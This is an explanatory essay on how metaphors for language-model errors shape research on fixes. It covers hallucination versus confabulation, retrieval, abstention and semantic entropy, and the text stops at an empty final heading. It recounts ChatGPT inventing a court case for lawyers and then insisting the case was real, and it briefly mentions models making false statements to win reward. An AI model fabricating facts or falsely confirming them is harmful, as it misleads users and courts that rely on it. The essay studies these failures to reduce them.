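# How metaphors for AI model errors steer which fixes researchers pursue

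## How the name of an error can point to a fix

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers have not agreed on a name for these errors. The most common is *hallucination*, and others include confabulation, guess, bullshit, bug and misgeneralization. These words come from psychiatry, everyday speech, philosophy, software engineering and the theory of machine learning, and each suggests a cause of the error and therefore a fix. A *framing* is a name together with the cause and fix it suggests. A framing's *mitigation agenda* is the set of fixes that researchers who use it build, test and fund.

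One such error reached a federal court in New York in March 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyers responded by citing *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, supposedly a 2019 Eleventh Circuit decision, which ChatGPT had made up. The judge, Castel (2023), described its flaws in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. The volume and page number belong to a real case from a different court, *J.D. v. Azar*. Of the three real judges named on the opinion, one sits on another circuit. The text begins with a claim over the death of George Varghese but later describes an Anish Varghese who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. It also cites at least five other decisions that do not exist as cited. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it said yes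 and repeated the citation, in a reply that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

Cases like Mata's have since become routine. The scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material. By April 2026 it held more than 1,300 decisions, about 800 of them from US courts, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. The database includes only cases that judges noticed and wrote about, so it can't be used to calculate any model's error rate.

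### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It learns to do this during *pretraining*, when developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. This trains the model to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was true.

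*Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scored highly. The score may come from human raters or, in fields such as mathematics, from a program that checks the result.

A model can give different answers to the same question because of *sampling*. The software usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. If one continuation has a probability of 70 percent and another 30 percent, about three runs in ten will take the second. The model then uses each drawn token to compute the next, so an early draw can change the rest of the answer.

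Developers also add retrieval and abstention to try to reduce errors. *Retrieval* means fetching documents, such as court decisions from a database, and placing them in the model's input so that it can base its answer on them. *Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

### One error, several repairs

Calling *Varghese* a hallucination locates the error in the relation between the text and the world, since the model produced a law report without a real one to work from. The obvious fix is to connect the model's answer to real sources, either by retrieving them before it answers or by checking every citation afterward. Vendors of legal research tools built retrieval into their products, but this has not solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates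 of 17 to 33 percent in such tools.

Calling the error a "guess" implies that the model's mistake was to answer at all. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority showing that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing an airline, and Avianca's lawyers replied that the brief cited no real authority for this. If the training text contained none either, the model had nothing to recall. A developer who thinks this way will want to change the scoring so that an honest "I found no such case" scores higher than a confident invention.

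A programmer who hears "bug" looks for a place. Some component put out a citation with no case behind it; an engineer should find that component and patch it, and the rest of the system can stay as it is. (The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra disliked the word even for ordinary software, because it made a programmer's mistake sound like something that had crept in from outside.)

Unlike the other names, misgeneralization, the learning of a wrong rule, implies that nothing malfunctioned. In almost all published legal writing, text formatted as a citation cites a real case. A model could therefore do equally well in training by learning "write what looks like a citation" or "cite a case that exists". The first rule would produce something very like *Varghese*, which was correctly formatted but contained legal analysis that Castel called "gibberish". Correcting a single output would leave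 the rule in place, so the fix has to come from training on examples where the two rules give different results.

The details of the case do not settle which of these is right. *Varghese*, the invented opinion, cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision in volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*. A case of that name exists, but the Supreme Court decided it in 1996, and it is in volume 516 of the *U.S. Reports*. The mistake could be read as a garbled memory that access to the source would have corrected, a guess pieced together from fragments, or the normal result of a rule about the form of citations.

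### Metaphors that set the problem

The philosopher Donald Schön described this situation in a 1979 essay, *Generative metaphor*, cited here in its later edition (Schön, 1993). The essay treats metaphor as a way of seeing rather than a decorative oddity of language. In Schön's account, people carry a frame over from one domain of experience to another and so "set the problems we later try to solve". Schön calls this process generative metaphor.

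The best-known example of a generative metaphor is slum housing, summarized in *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, an encyclopedia entry from the Union of International Associations. Planners who see a slum as a blight or disease choose the matching remedy, surgery, and clear it away, while others looking at the same streets may see a natural community and look for ways to improve the life already there. For Schön, the defining feature of a generative metaphor is that it makes both the fault and its remedy seem obvious. He thought the effect was strongest when nobody noticed the metaphor, a claim psychologists later tested in experiments. Schön advised spelling the metaphor out, then listing where the likeness holds and where it fails.

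Schön also held that facts cannot settle a conflict between frames, because each side has already picked out the facts that its frame makes relevant. That is persuasive for slums, where the parties want different things, but less so for engineering, as another of his examples shows. In Erard's retelling in *See through words*, product researchers were puzzling over why a brush with synthetic bristles would not spread paint smoothly, until one of them exclaimed that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. The remark was false by any ordinary standard, but it drew attention to the spaces between the bristles, and new bristle designs followed. The researchers could test these designs by seeing whether they spread paint smoothly. Disputes over model errors resemble the paintbrush case more than the slum case, at least where the framings lead people to expect different results from the same experiment.

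### Names that assume what they should show

Three years before Schön's essay, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about names in artificial intelligence. His "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976) made fun of "wishful mnemonics", labels that programmers take from the ability they hope a piece of code will have. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the central passage, in which McDermott argues that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. He admitted to making the same mistakes (Paine, 2009).

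Mitchell extends the point from code to tests. A benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its name leads to headlines saying that computers read better than people, although the systems of the time could score well on it through statistical shortcuts. Mitchell thinks such words also unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, and doubts the usual defense that the words are only shorthand and experts know better.

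McDermott was writing about names for abilities, but names for errors also imply abilities, though less visibly. Calling something a lapse assumes an ability that lapsed, and saying that a person is hallucinating implies that their perception ordinarily works. In *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, Sariyar (2026) objects to "hallucination" because the word presupposes a breakdown between perception and reality, and a language model has no senses to break down. Sariyar also objects to "confabulation" and "bullshit" because they presume an agent with some attitude toward the truth. These objections don't prove the words wrong about the mechanism, since a metaphor can be useful without being literally true, as when a paintbrush is described as a pump. But they do show that the assumption needing evidence is that a reliable process underlies a model's output and errors are occasional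 departures from it. We can call this assumption the *misfire picture*.

### Knowing something and showing it

The misfire picture makes sense only if a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. In linguistics, Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, but Chomsky attributed these to factors such as limited memory and distraction, so they do not show that the speaker lacks the grammar.

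Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to machine failures. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb, whereas an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Both failures look alike from the outside, so Firestone borrows a way to tell them apart from developmental and animal psychology, which is to remove the obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but in experiments that don't require them to use their hands, they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which shows that they had the knowledge. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. Nim learned some words but never the syntax, which suggests that the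 vocal tract had not been the main obstacle.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) redefine a language model's competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't mention knowledge. They collect cases in which a model has the capacity but still fails. Sometimes the format of the question is the obstacle. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence. The probabilities often revealed a better grasp of grammar than the models' answers did. In another case, the obstacle was too little computation. An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars and needing larger jars because the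 ___ were "too big". It favored "jars" after a few internal steps but switched to the correct "glow sticks" when given more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite dangers, reading human-like abilities into a model too easily and dismissing an ability because it doesn't appear in the human way.

These are good cases for the misfire picture, but they concern grammar and reasoning, where a general rule yields the answer. A citation is an arbitrary fact. A model can't work out a page number in the *Federal Reporter* by reasoning, so if it never stored the number, it has no competence that better conditions could bring out. The misfire picture could easily be right about some kinds of questions and wrong about others.

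### What the misfire picture predicts

Spelled out as Schön recommended, the picture yields three predictions that experiments can check.

The right answer should usually be available inside the model even when the output is wrong. Researchers can look for it by changing the conditions, as Firestone's psychologists did. In a *re-elicitation test*, they ask the same question in equivalent wordings and settings and check whether the right answer ever appears. They can also examine the model's probabilities or internal states directly. No correct citation existed for *Varghese*, so the right answer would have been some sign that the case was unknown. The lawyer's follow-up question was a crude re-elicitation test and produced no such sign, but a single question in a conversation that already contained the invented case is weak evidence.

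Repeated attempts should also give scattered errors. Much practical advice depends on this prediction. If a model gets a question wrong in one attempt out of five, independently each time, taking the majority answer from five attempts lowers the chance of error from 20 percent to about 6, even if all the wrong answers agree. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time to one question in five, voting leaves the error rate at 20 percent, and the agreement makes the wrong answers look well supported. Competence alone does not guarantee scattered errors. Chomsky allowed that errors of performance could be "random or characteristic", and "swimmed" is characteristic because it follows the regular rule for the past tense. A model might therefore have the competence to answer correctly and still make the same error every time.

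Finally, one error should not make another more likely. If that holds, a reader who finds one false citation in a brief learns nothing about the rest. In Mata's case, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions that they could not find, and *Varghese* contained several fabrications of its own. Sampling could plausibly cause such clusters, because a false statement, once written, becomes part of the text from which the model continues. But errors also cluster when the question is hard, or when the lawyer wants a precedent that doesn't exist. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to hold the question fixed and vary only whether the text so far already contains a mistake.

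## Hallucination: output that departs from its source

People now call almost any false statement by a chatbot a hallucination. Computer scientists used the word for decades before chatbots like ChatGPT, and some used it for something they wanted a program to do. *Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024) traces the word's separate histories in image processing and text processing.

### From a technique to an error

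In image processing, the word had a favorable meaning. Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis was about cleaning up fingerprint images. Mjolsness first built a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, and called this stage "hallucination". The next step was to modify the network so that, given a noisy print, it would produce a clean one close to the original input.

Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, did something similar for surveillance cameras, which often capture a face in only a few pixels. Their program stored sharp photographs of faces. For each point in the enlarged picture, it found the stored face that most resembled the blurred face at that spot and copied its fine detail. It then computed the image that best agreed with both the copied detail and the blurred input. Given three slightly shifted images of 12 by 16 pixels, it produced a portrait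 of 96 by 128 pixels that closely resembled the original. The portrait included eyebrows and lips, although the input held little evidence of them.

Baker and Kanade tested the method on 100 faces for which they had the sharp originals. With about 5,000 training images, it almost always came closer to the original than standard interpolation, which fills in new pixels by smoothing between the old ones. On pictures of other things, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than interpolation. In both cases the method added the detail that faces usually have, which helped only when the picture showed a face. In this sense of the word, all the added pixels were hallucinated, including the accurate ones.

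In text processing, the word meant an error from the start. Pearson's earliest example is a 1982 report by John Tait on FRUMP, an early program for analyzing texts. Tait complained of a "hallucination of matches", meaning that FRUMP found what it expected in a text regardless of what the text said. He thought it would probably be better for the program to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text, which researchers now call abstention.

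The word returned to text processing with neural machine translation. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained systems on one kind of text and tested them on another. Given the German for "Look around you", a line from film subtitles, a neural system trained only on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", and one trained on software manuals and similar texts produced "Switches to paused". An older statistical system, trained on medical texts, left some words in German and produced "Schaue by dich around", which is useless, but any reader can see that it is wrong. Koehn and Knowles worried that the fluent "hallucinated content" of the neural systems would mislead people who wanted the gist of a foreign text.

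A year later, in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) defined hallucinations as translations "completely untethered from the source material". Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, used the word for captions that mention objects missing from the picture. Both papers used it for a kind of failure, whereas it had previously referred to a method. In both fields, a checker could still compare the output with its source, either a sentence or a photograph.

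A person who asks a chatbot about a lawsuit usually supplies a question and no document, so the answer has no source to depart from, and anyone checking it has to find out what is true. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases for definitions of the term and found 333 papers that gave or borrowed one. Hardly any of the papers from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 were outside computer science. Afterward, researchers in medicine and other fields defined the word for themselves, sometimes in contradictory ways. A recent definition by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, covers content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or "fabricated without a reliable grounding basis". A wrong sum would count under this definition, although it has little in common with a translation about souls.

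### Where the word fits best

The analogy with human hallucination works best when there is a source. Maleki and colleagues report that Ji and colleagues, in a survey of the field, justified the term with a medical definition: a percept that a waking person has "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus". For a translation system, the stimulus is the sentence it has to translate. Nothing in "Schaue um dich herum" prompts a remark about souls. Someone who knows both languages can confirm this by comparing the two short texts, without any other knowledge of the world.

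Hallucinations in translation also fit the misfire picture. According to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), they are much rarer than in summarization or question answering, and hard to observe when the input is clean. Researchers can provoke them by adding misspellings to the input or changing its capitalization.

Summarization is different. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems that compress a BBC news article into one sentence. They called a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article, and they divided the unsupported parts into two types:

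- An *intrinsic hallucination* misrepresents material that is in the source. One article described Sadiq Khan as the likely Labour candidate for mayor of London, and a system called Khan the "former London mayor".
- An *extrinsic hallucination* adds material that is not in the source. Another system's summary of the same article renamed the Conservative candidate, Zac Goldsmith, "Nigel Goldsmith".

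Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators judge each summary of 500 articles. More than 70 percent of the one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, and most of the hallucinations were extrinsic. One likely cause was that the systems learned from summaries written by BBC journalists, who often included facts that the article did not mention. For the article on the London election, the journalist's own summary correctly gave the year as 2016, but this counts as a hallucination under Maynez and colleagues' definition because the article did not state the year.

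This example shows that being faithful to a source is different from being correct. One of the systems also added "2016", probably from its pretraining. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions when they were true, but found that more than 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were false. They also noted that researchers disagreed on whether a summary may contain true facts from outside the source.

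### Measuring and filtering departures

If an error is a gap between output and source, a natural first step is to measure the gap. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, did this for programs that turned basketball statistics into game reports. They trained a second program to extract claims from a report, such as that the Miami Heat scored 95 points, and look each one up in the table of statistics. The report's accuracy score was the share of claims found in the table. This approach was feasible because extracting a claim from a text is much easier than writing a good text. Their extractor was over 90 percent accurate but recovered only about 60 percent of the facts it should have found, so it could miss false claims.

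Rohrbach and colleagues built a similar measure for captions, called CHAIR. It has two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One system described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is false, so the caption's CHAIR_i, the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image, is 1/3. Another system left out the bench and got everything right, yet its caption scored lower on a standard measure of similarity to human captions, at 0.54 against 0.87. Across the systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested on ordinary images, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Training a system directly to raise the similarity score often increased this percentage,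 in one case from 8.4 to 13.6.

To find the cause, they also tested whether a program given only the image would have predicted each invented object, and whether a program given only the preceding words would have. In one example, a system captioned a picture of broccoli as "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The fork was predictable from the preceding words but not from the image. Systems that hallucinated more tended to make more errors of this kind, which suggests that the errors came from learned language patterns more than from random noise. CHAIR is still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to the long descriptions that current models write.

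For text, Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic measures with their annotators' judgments. The usual measures count the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Textual entailment, in which a program estimates whether the summary follows from the article, was a better guide to faithfulness. They suggested using it in training as well as testing.

Once a program can detect a departure, developers can filter or repair the output. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes such a system for translation, based on 3,415 translations that people had labeled by type of error. A simple detector flags a suspect translation, the system generates several alternatives, and a scoring program picks the best of them. Repair can also introduce errors. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) tested a method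 that replaced unsupported names in summaries with names from the source. When the source contained no correct replacement, the method inserted a wrong name from it, which turned an extrinsic hallucination into an intrinsic one.

Under this framing, researchers can change a model's data and training as well as check its finished text. Agarwal and colleagues made hallucinations significantly rarer by adding to the training data, and Lamba and colleagues treat such changes as a separate category, "prevention". But the measures all need something to check the output against, and when a user asks a chatbot an open question, somebody has to provide it.

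### Retrieval puts a source back

Retrieval supplies the missing source. In a tool for legal research it typically works as follows:

1. The developer splits a collection of court decisions into short passages. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a lawyer asks a question, the same model converts the question into numbers, and a search program picks out the passages whose numbers are closest. Many tools add an ordinary keyword search.
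3. The software puts these passages into the language model's input, together with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them.
4. The model generates its answer one token at a time, as it always does. Another program may then check whether each cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

Each step can fail. The collection may lack the decision that settles the question. The search may return a passage that uses the same words about a different issue, or a decision that a higher court has since overruled. In the last step, the passages make some continuations more probable, but the model can still produce text that departs from them. If Mata's lawyers had searched a real database for *Varghese*, they would have found nothing, and a tool built on that database would still have needed to report the empty result instead of inventing a case.

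Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial tools of this kind in their 2025 article, the source of the 17 to 33 percent rates given above. They put just over 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Retrieval helped, since GPT-4 did worse without it. Some of the remaining errors came from the search, which returned authorities that did not apply. In others, the tool had a relevant decision but misread it, for example by taking one party's argument for the court's view, which a better search would not correct. The tests date from 2024, and newer models may read more carefully, so the rates are a poor guide to today's products. Errors probably still arise in both the search and the reading, though.

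Summarization isolates the second kind of error, because the system always has the right document. Maynez and colleagues tested systems far weaker than current models, and the 70 percent hallucination rate they found does not carry over. Still, their two types of hallucination are useful to look for when retrieval has found the right passage. The model may distort that passage or add material from elsewhere.

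### The dispute over the word

Critics object to "hallucination" as both inaccurate and stigmatizing. Østergaard and a coauthor, writing in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, shared Sariyar's objection that a language model has no senses. According to Maleki and colleagues, the two added that a model's errors come from its data and prompts, not from a missing stimulus. The two also argued that naming faulty software after a symptom of schizophrenia could undo some of the work done to reduce the stigma of mental illness. Maleki and colleagues point out that "delusion" and "confabulation", two proposed replacements, are also linked to mental illness, and they prefer "fabrication".

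Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), argues that the word slows repairs. Marwala writes that it makes a predictable result of the model's design sound like a mysterious glitch, which draws attention away from causes such as poor training data or the lack of fact-checking. The research described above does not support this, at least for specialists. Rohrbach and colleagues called the errors hallucinations and traced many of them to habits of language. Maynez and colleagues also used the word, and pointed to the journalists' summaries in the training data.

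The objection is more plausible when it concerns the public. In August 2026, a user of the social network Bluesky asked the Associated Press to ban "hallucinate" from its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. The user called it "an inaccurate, industry-friendly term", as quoted in PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026). PetaPixel got the impression that the AP would not change its position for now but might return to the question.

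Three months later, Nicholas Vincent and colleagues at Simon Fraser University published a study of the AI industry's vocabulary in *AI and Ethics*. According to the university's *'Glosslighting' the public* (2026), they think "hallucination" suggests a humanlike system that made a simple mistake, whereas they consider false output a systemic error for which a company should answer. This is a criticism of the misfire picture, with the added charge that it protects the company.

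The writer Naomi Klein suspects that the industry chose the word for that reason, but Pearson finds that the history does not support this. Some journalists date the term to a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, but Tait and Mjolsness were using it three decades earlier. Pearson does accept that companies profit from it now.

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) use "glosslighting" for the practice of giving a familiar word a narrow technical meaning while still benefiting from the familiar one. "Hallucination" is their first example. When a headline reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, AI models hallucinate less than humans, readers may picture two minds of the same kind. If anyone objects, a researcher can reply that the word only means a type of statistical error. LaCroix and colleagues argue that this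 can happen even when every speaker is sincere, because institutions reward language that works on several audiences at once.

The simplest defense of "hallucination" is that people understand it. People talk about a computer's memory without thinking of human recollection, and "hallucination" may also be becoming a dead metaphor, one whose original image no longer affects anyone's thinking. Even LaCroix and colleagues accept that much ambiguity in ordinary language is harmless. In 2023, when dictionaries made "hallucinate" their word of the year, Dictionary.com reported 46 percent more searches for it, so the new sense was still unfamiliar enough to look up. It is more familiar now. Experiments on readers could test whether it still misleads them, but the critics rely mostly on analysis of the language.

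If the metaphor is dead, few people will come away believing that chatbots see things, but this defense works less well against two other objections. For someone with schizophrenia, the medical sense is still part of daily life, even if programmers no longer notice it. Researchers who understand the word can also disagree about what it covers. If a summary correctly adds "2016" to an article that never gives the year, one researcher may count it as a hallucination and another may not, so their published rates could differ even if they tested the same model on the same articles.

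## Confabulation and guessing: filling a gap in knowledge

When a user asks an open question, there is often no source text for the answer to contradict, so some researchers describe a false answer by what the model lacked. If nothing in its training settled the question, the model filled a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. Writers who call this *confabulation* compare the model to a patient with a failing memory. Others call it guessing and compare the model to a student in an exam. The comparisons come from neurology and statistics, but they have led researchers to much the same fixes: estimate a model's uncertainty, let it abstain, and grade tests so that abstaining can score higher than a wrong answer.

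### Honest lying

In medicine, confabulation means producing a false memory without meaning to deceive. It is most common in people with severe memory loss, such as patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome. When asked about yesterday, a patient may describe a lunch with colleagues that never happened, and believe it. Such stories usually fit the patient's life because the patient builds them from general knowledge of how a day goes. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one theory, that a healthy mind checks a retrieved memory against other memories, what the person has already said and the task at hand. On this theory, people confabulate when the check fails.

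Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued for using "confabulation" to describe language models' errors. They agreed with other critics that a language model has no senses to hallucinate with. They argued that confabulation, a mistaken reconstruction shaped by existing knowledge, expectations and context, is closer to how a model produces text from learned patterns. They conceded that the word is less widely understood and less evocative than "hallucination".

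They are less convincing about the cause. They thought the invented details probably came from the probabilistic way in which models produce output. Sampling explains why a model's answers vary, but it can't be the whole reason they are false. Software that always takes the most likely token will normally give the same answer every time, and if the model never learned the fact, that answer will probably be wrong.

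### The missing right hemisphere

Smith and colleagues wanted the metaphor to guide how models are developed as well as how their errors are described. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right side of the brain. In their account, the right hemisphere handles context, emotion and nonverbal cues. When it fails, the left hemisphere takes over, and thinking becomes literal, attached to detail and order, and overconfident. They compared current language models to a left hemisphere alone, with an enormous store of information and no way to put it in context.

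If that is the fault, the fix is to add something that does the right hemisphere's job. For now, Smith and colleagues gave that job to people, who would check a model's output before anyone acted on it, especially in medicine. They also expected several specialized models to interact soon in a structured way, much as brain regions do.

This is a generative metaphor in Schön's sense, since the same picture describes the fault and suggests the repair. It gives some reason to separate the part of a system that writes from the part that checks. But a healthy person's editor can check a story against real memories, while a human reviewer must first learn the answer or look it up. One of Mata's lawyers checked *Varghese* by asking ChatGPT about it, and the picture of the two hemispheres gives no reason to use a legal database instead.

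The proposal to use several models has a similar weakness. Models that learned from much the same text may have the same gaps and fill them in the same way, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The hemispheres in the analogy help each other because they work differently, so the analogy supports combining models that differ in what they have learned or how they check. Human review and interacting models may both reduce errors. Brain anatomy can suggest trying these methods, but only trials can show whether they work.

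### Sorting errors by clinical type

De Boer and colleagues, who work in psychiatry, apply the clinical terms "confabulation" and "hallucination" to different systems. They call a chatbot's false statements confabulations, unless the chatbot is repeating a falsehood from its training data, in which case they call it misinformed. They reserve "hallucination" for speech recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke. Whisper does this more often when a recording is silent or the speaker is unclear. Similarly, people who hear voices are more prone to hear words in ambiguous sounds, and hearing loss raises the risk of hallucinations.

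Sorting the errors this way is useful because they need different fixes. Clearer audio helps a transcription program, and retrieval can fill a gap in a chatbot's knowledge, but neither removes a popular myth from the training text. One of their examples, though, is a poor fit for confabulation. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both people and models may answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Most people who make this mistake know the story, so they have no gap to fill, and "misfire" describes the mistake better.

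De Boer and colleagues also match psychiatric treatments with technical fixes. In cognitive behavioral therapy, patients learn to test an experience by asking whether it makes sense, just as a model can recheck its reasoning or estimate its uncertainty. Patients also ask other people what they perceived, just as several models can criticize one another's answers. Sleep corresponds to extra computation, because rest restores people's ability to monitor errors and extra computation often lowers a model's error rate. Engineers had already built most of these fixes for other reasons, so the comparison mainly organizes existing methods.

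The analogy is also limited to observable behavior, as de Boer and colleagues acknowledge, because the underlying mechanisms are "fundamentally different". The clinical word suggests a misfire because a confabulating patient has usually lost a check that once worked, but a newly pretrained language model has not lost any such check.

### Measuring arbitrary answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, defined confabulation in a way that a program could test. They call a claim a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, using identical instructions each time, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes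 the incorrect G12D.

Their method, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times. For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. A language program compares the answers in pairs. If each answer implies the other, they go in the same group, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
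3. The software computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

In the simplest version, p_i is the share of the answers that fall in group i, and the formula is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, each share is 0.5 and the entropy is H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69. A split of nine to one gives about 0.33, and ten different meanings give ln 10, about 2.30. A developer can choose a threshold for H above which the system warns the user, searches for a source or declines to answer.

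Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong, so the method can't detect the error when a model names the same nonexistent case ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their definition leaves out common misconceptions learned from training data, false statements made in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

They tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now old. They scored it by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.691. Asking the model to judge whether its own answer was true averaged 0.698, and a classifier trained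 on the model's internal states 0.687.

Farquhar and colleagues inferred that arbitrary errors were a main type of error, because some rival methods could also detect consistent errors and still did worse than theirs. This is some evidence for the inference, but the rival methods may just have been poor detectors. In 2026, researchers tested more directly which errors uncertainty methods catch.

Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. When one model dated the launch of a British television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method put the two answers in different groups and flagged a confabulation, although both were correct. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, criticize this all-or-nothing grouping, which can also depend on the order in which the program compares the answers.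 They let an answer belong partly to several groups and report more stable estimates from small samples.

Li and Du also define confabulation differently, as answering without sufficient knowledge, and treat arbitrary answers as a result of this. A model can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose a model answers "1 January" whenever it has no information about a birthday. It confabulates on Li and Du's definition because it answers without knowing the date, but its answers never vary, so their entropy is 0.

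### Errors as ordinary statistics

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call these errors hallucinations but explain them as guesses. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation has two parts, one about pretraining and one about tests. The part about pretraining starts from a yes/no task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones drawn from the training text and half of them errors picked at random. The task is to sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can serve as the sorter, because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a statement whose probability is above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues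 proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of training text that those texts make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, the model could predict the training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

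The proof covers both kinds of sorting error. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a probability above the cutoff and will sometimes write it. If the sorter rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model must spread the missing probability over other texts below the cutoff, and where false statements greatly outnumber valid ones, most of it goes to false ones.

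If the training text never mentions a person's birthday and the model always names a date, it has no information to go on and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The cutoff is 1/364, because there are 364 wrong dates, so the sorter rejects every date, including the right one. The sorter is therefore wrong about the valid half of the pile, an error rate of 1/2, and δ is 0 because it accepts nothing. By the theorem, the model's error rate when writing is at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 percent.

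Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and makes few spelling mistakes. Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as a few tokens instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and counted correctly. For this question, "guess" describes DeepSeek-V3's output but doesn't explain it, because the model lacked a good way to work on the word.

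### Facts that appear only once

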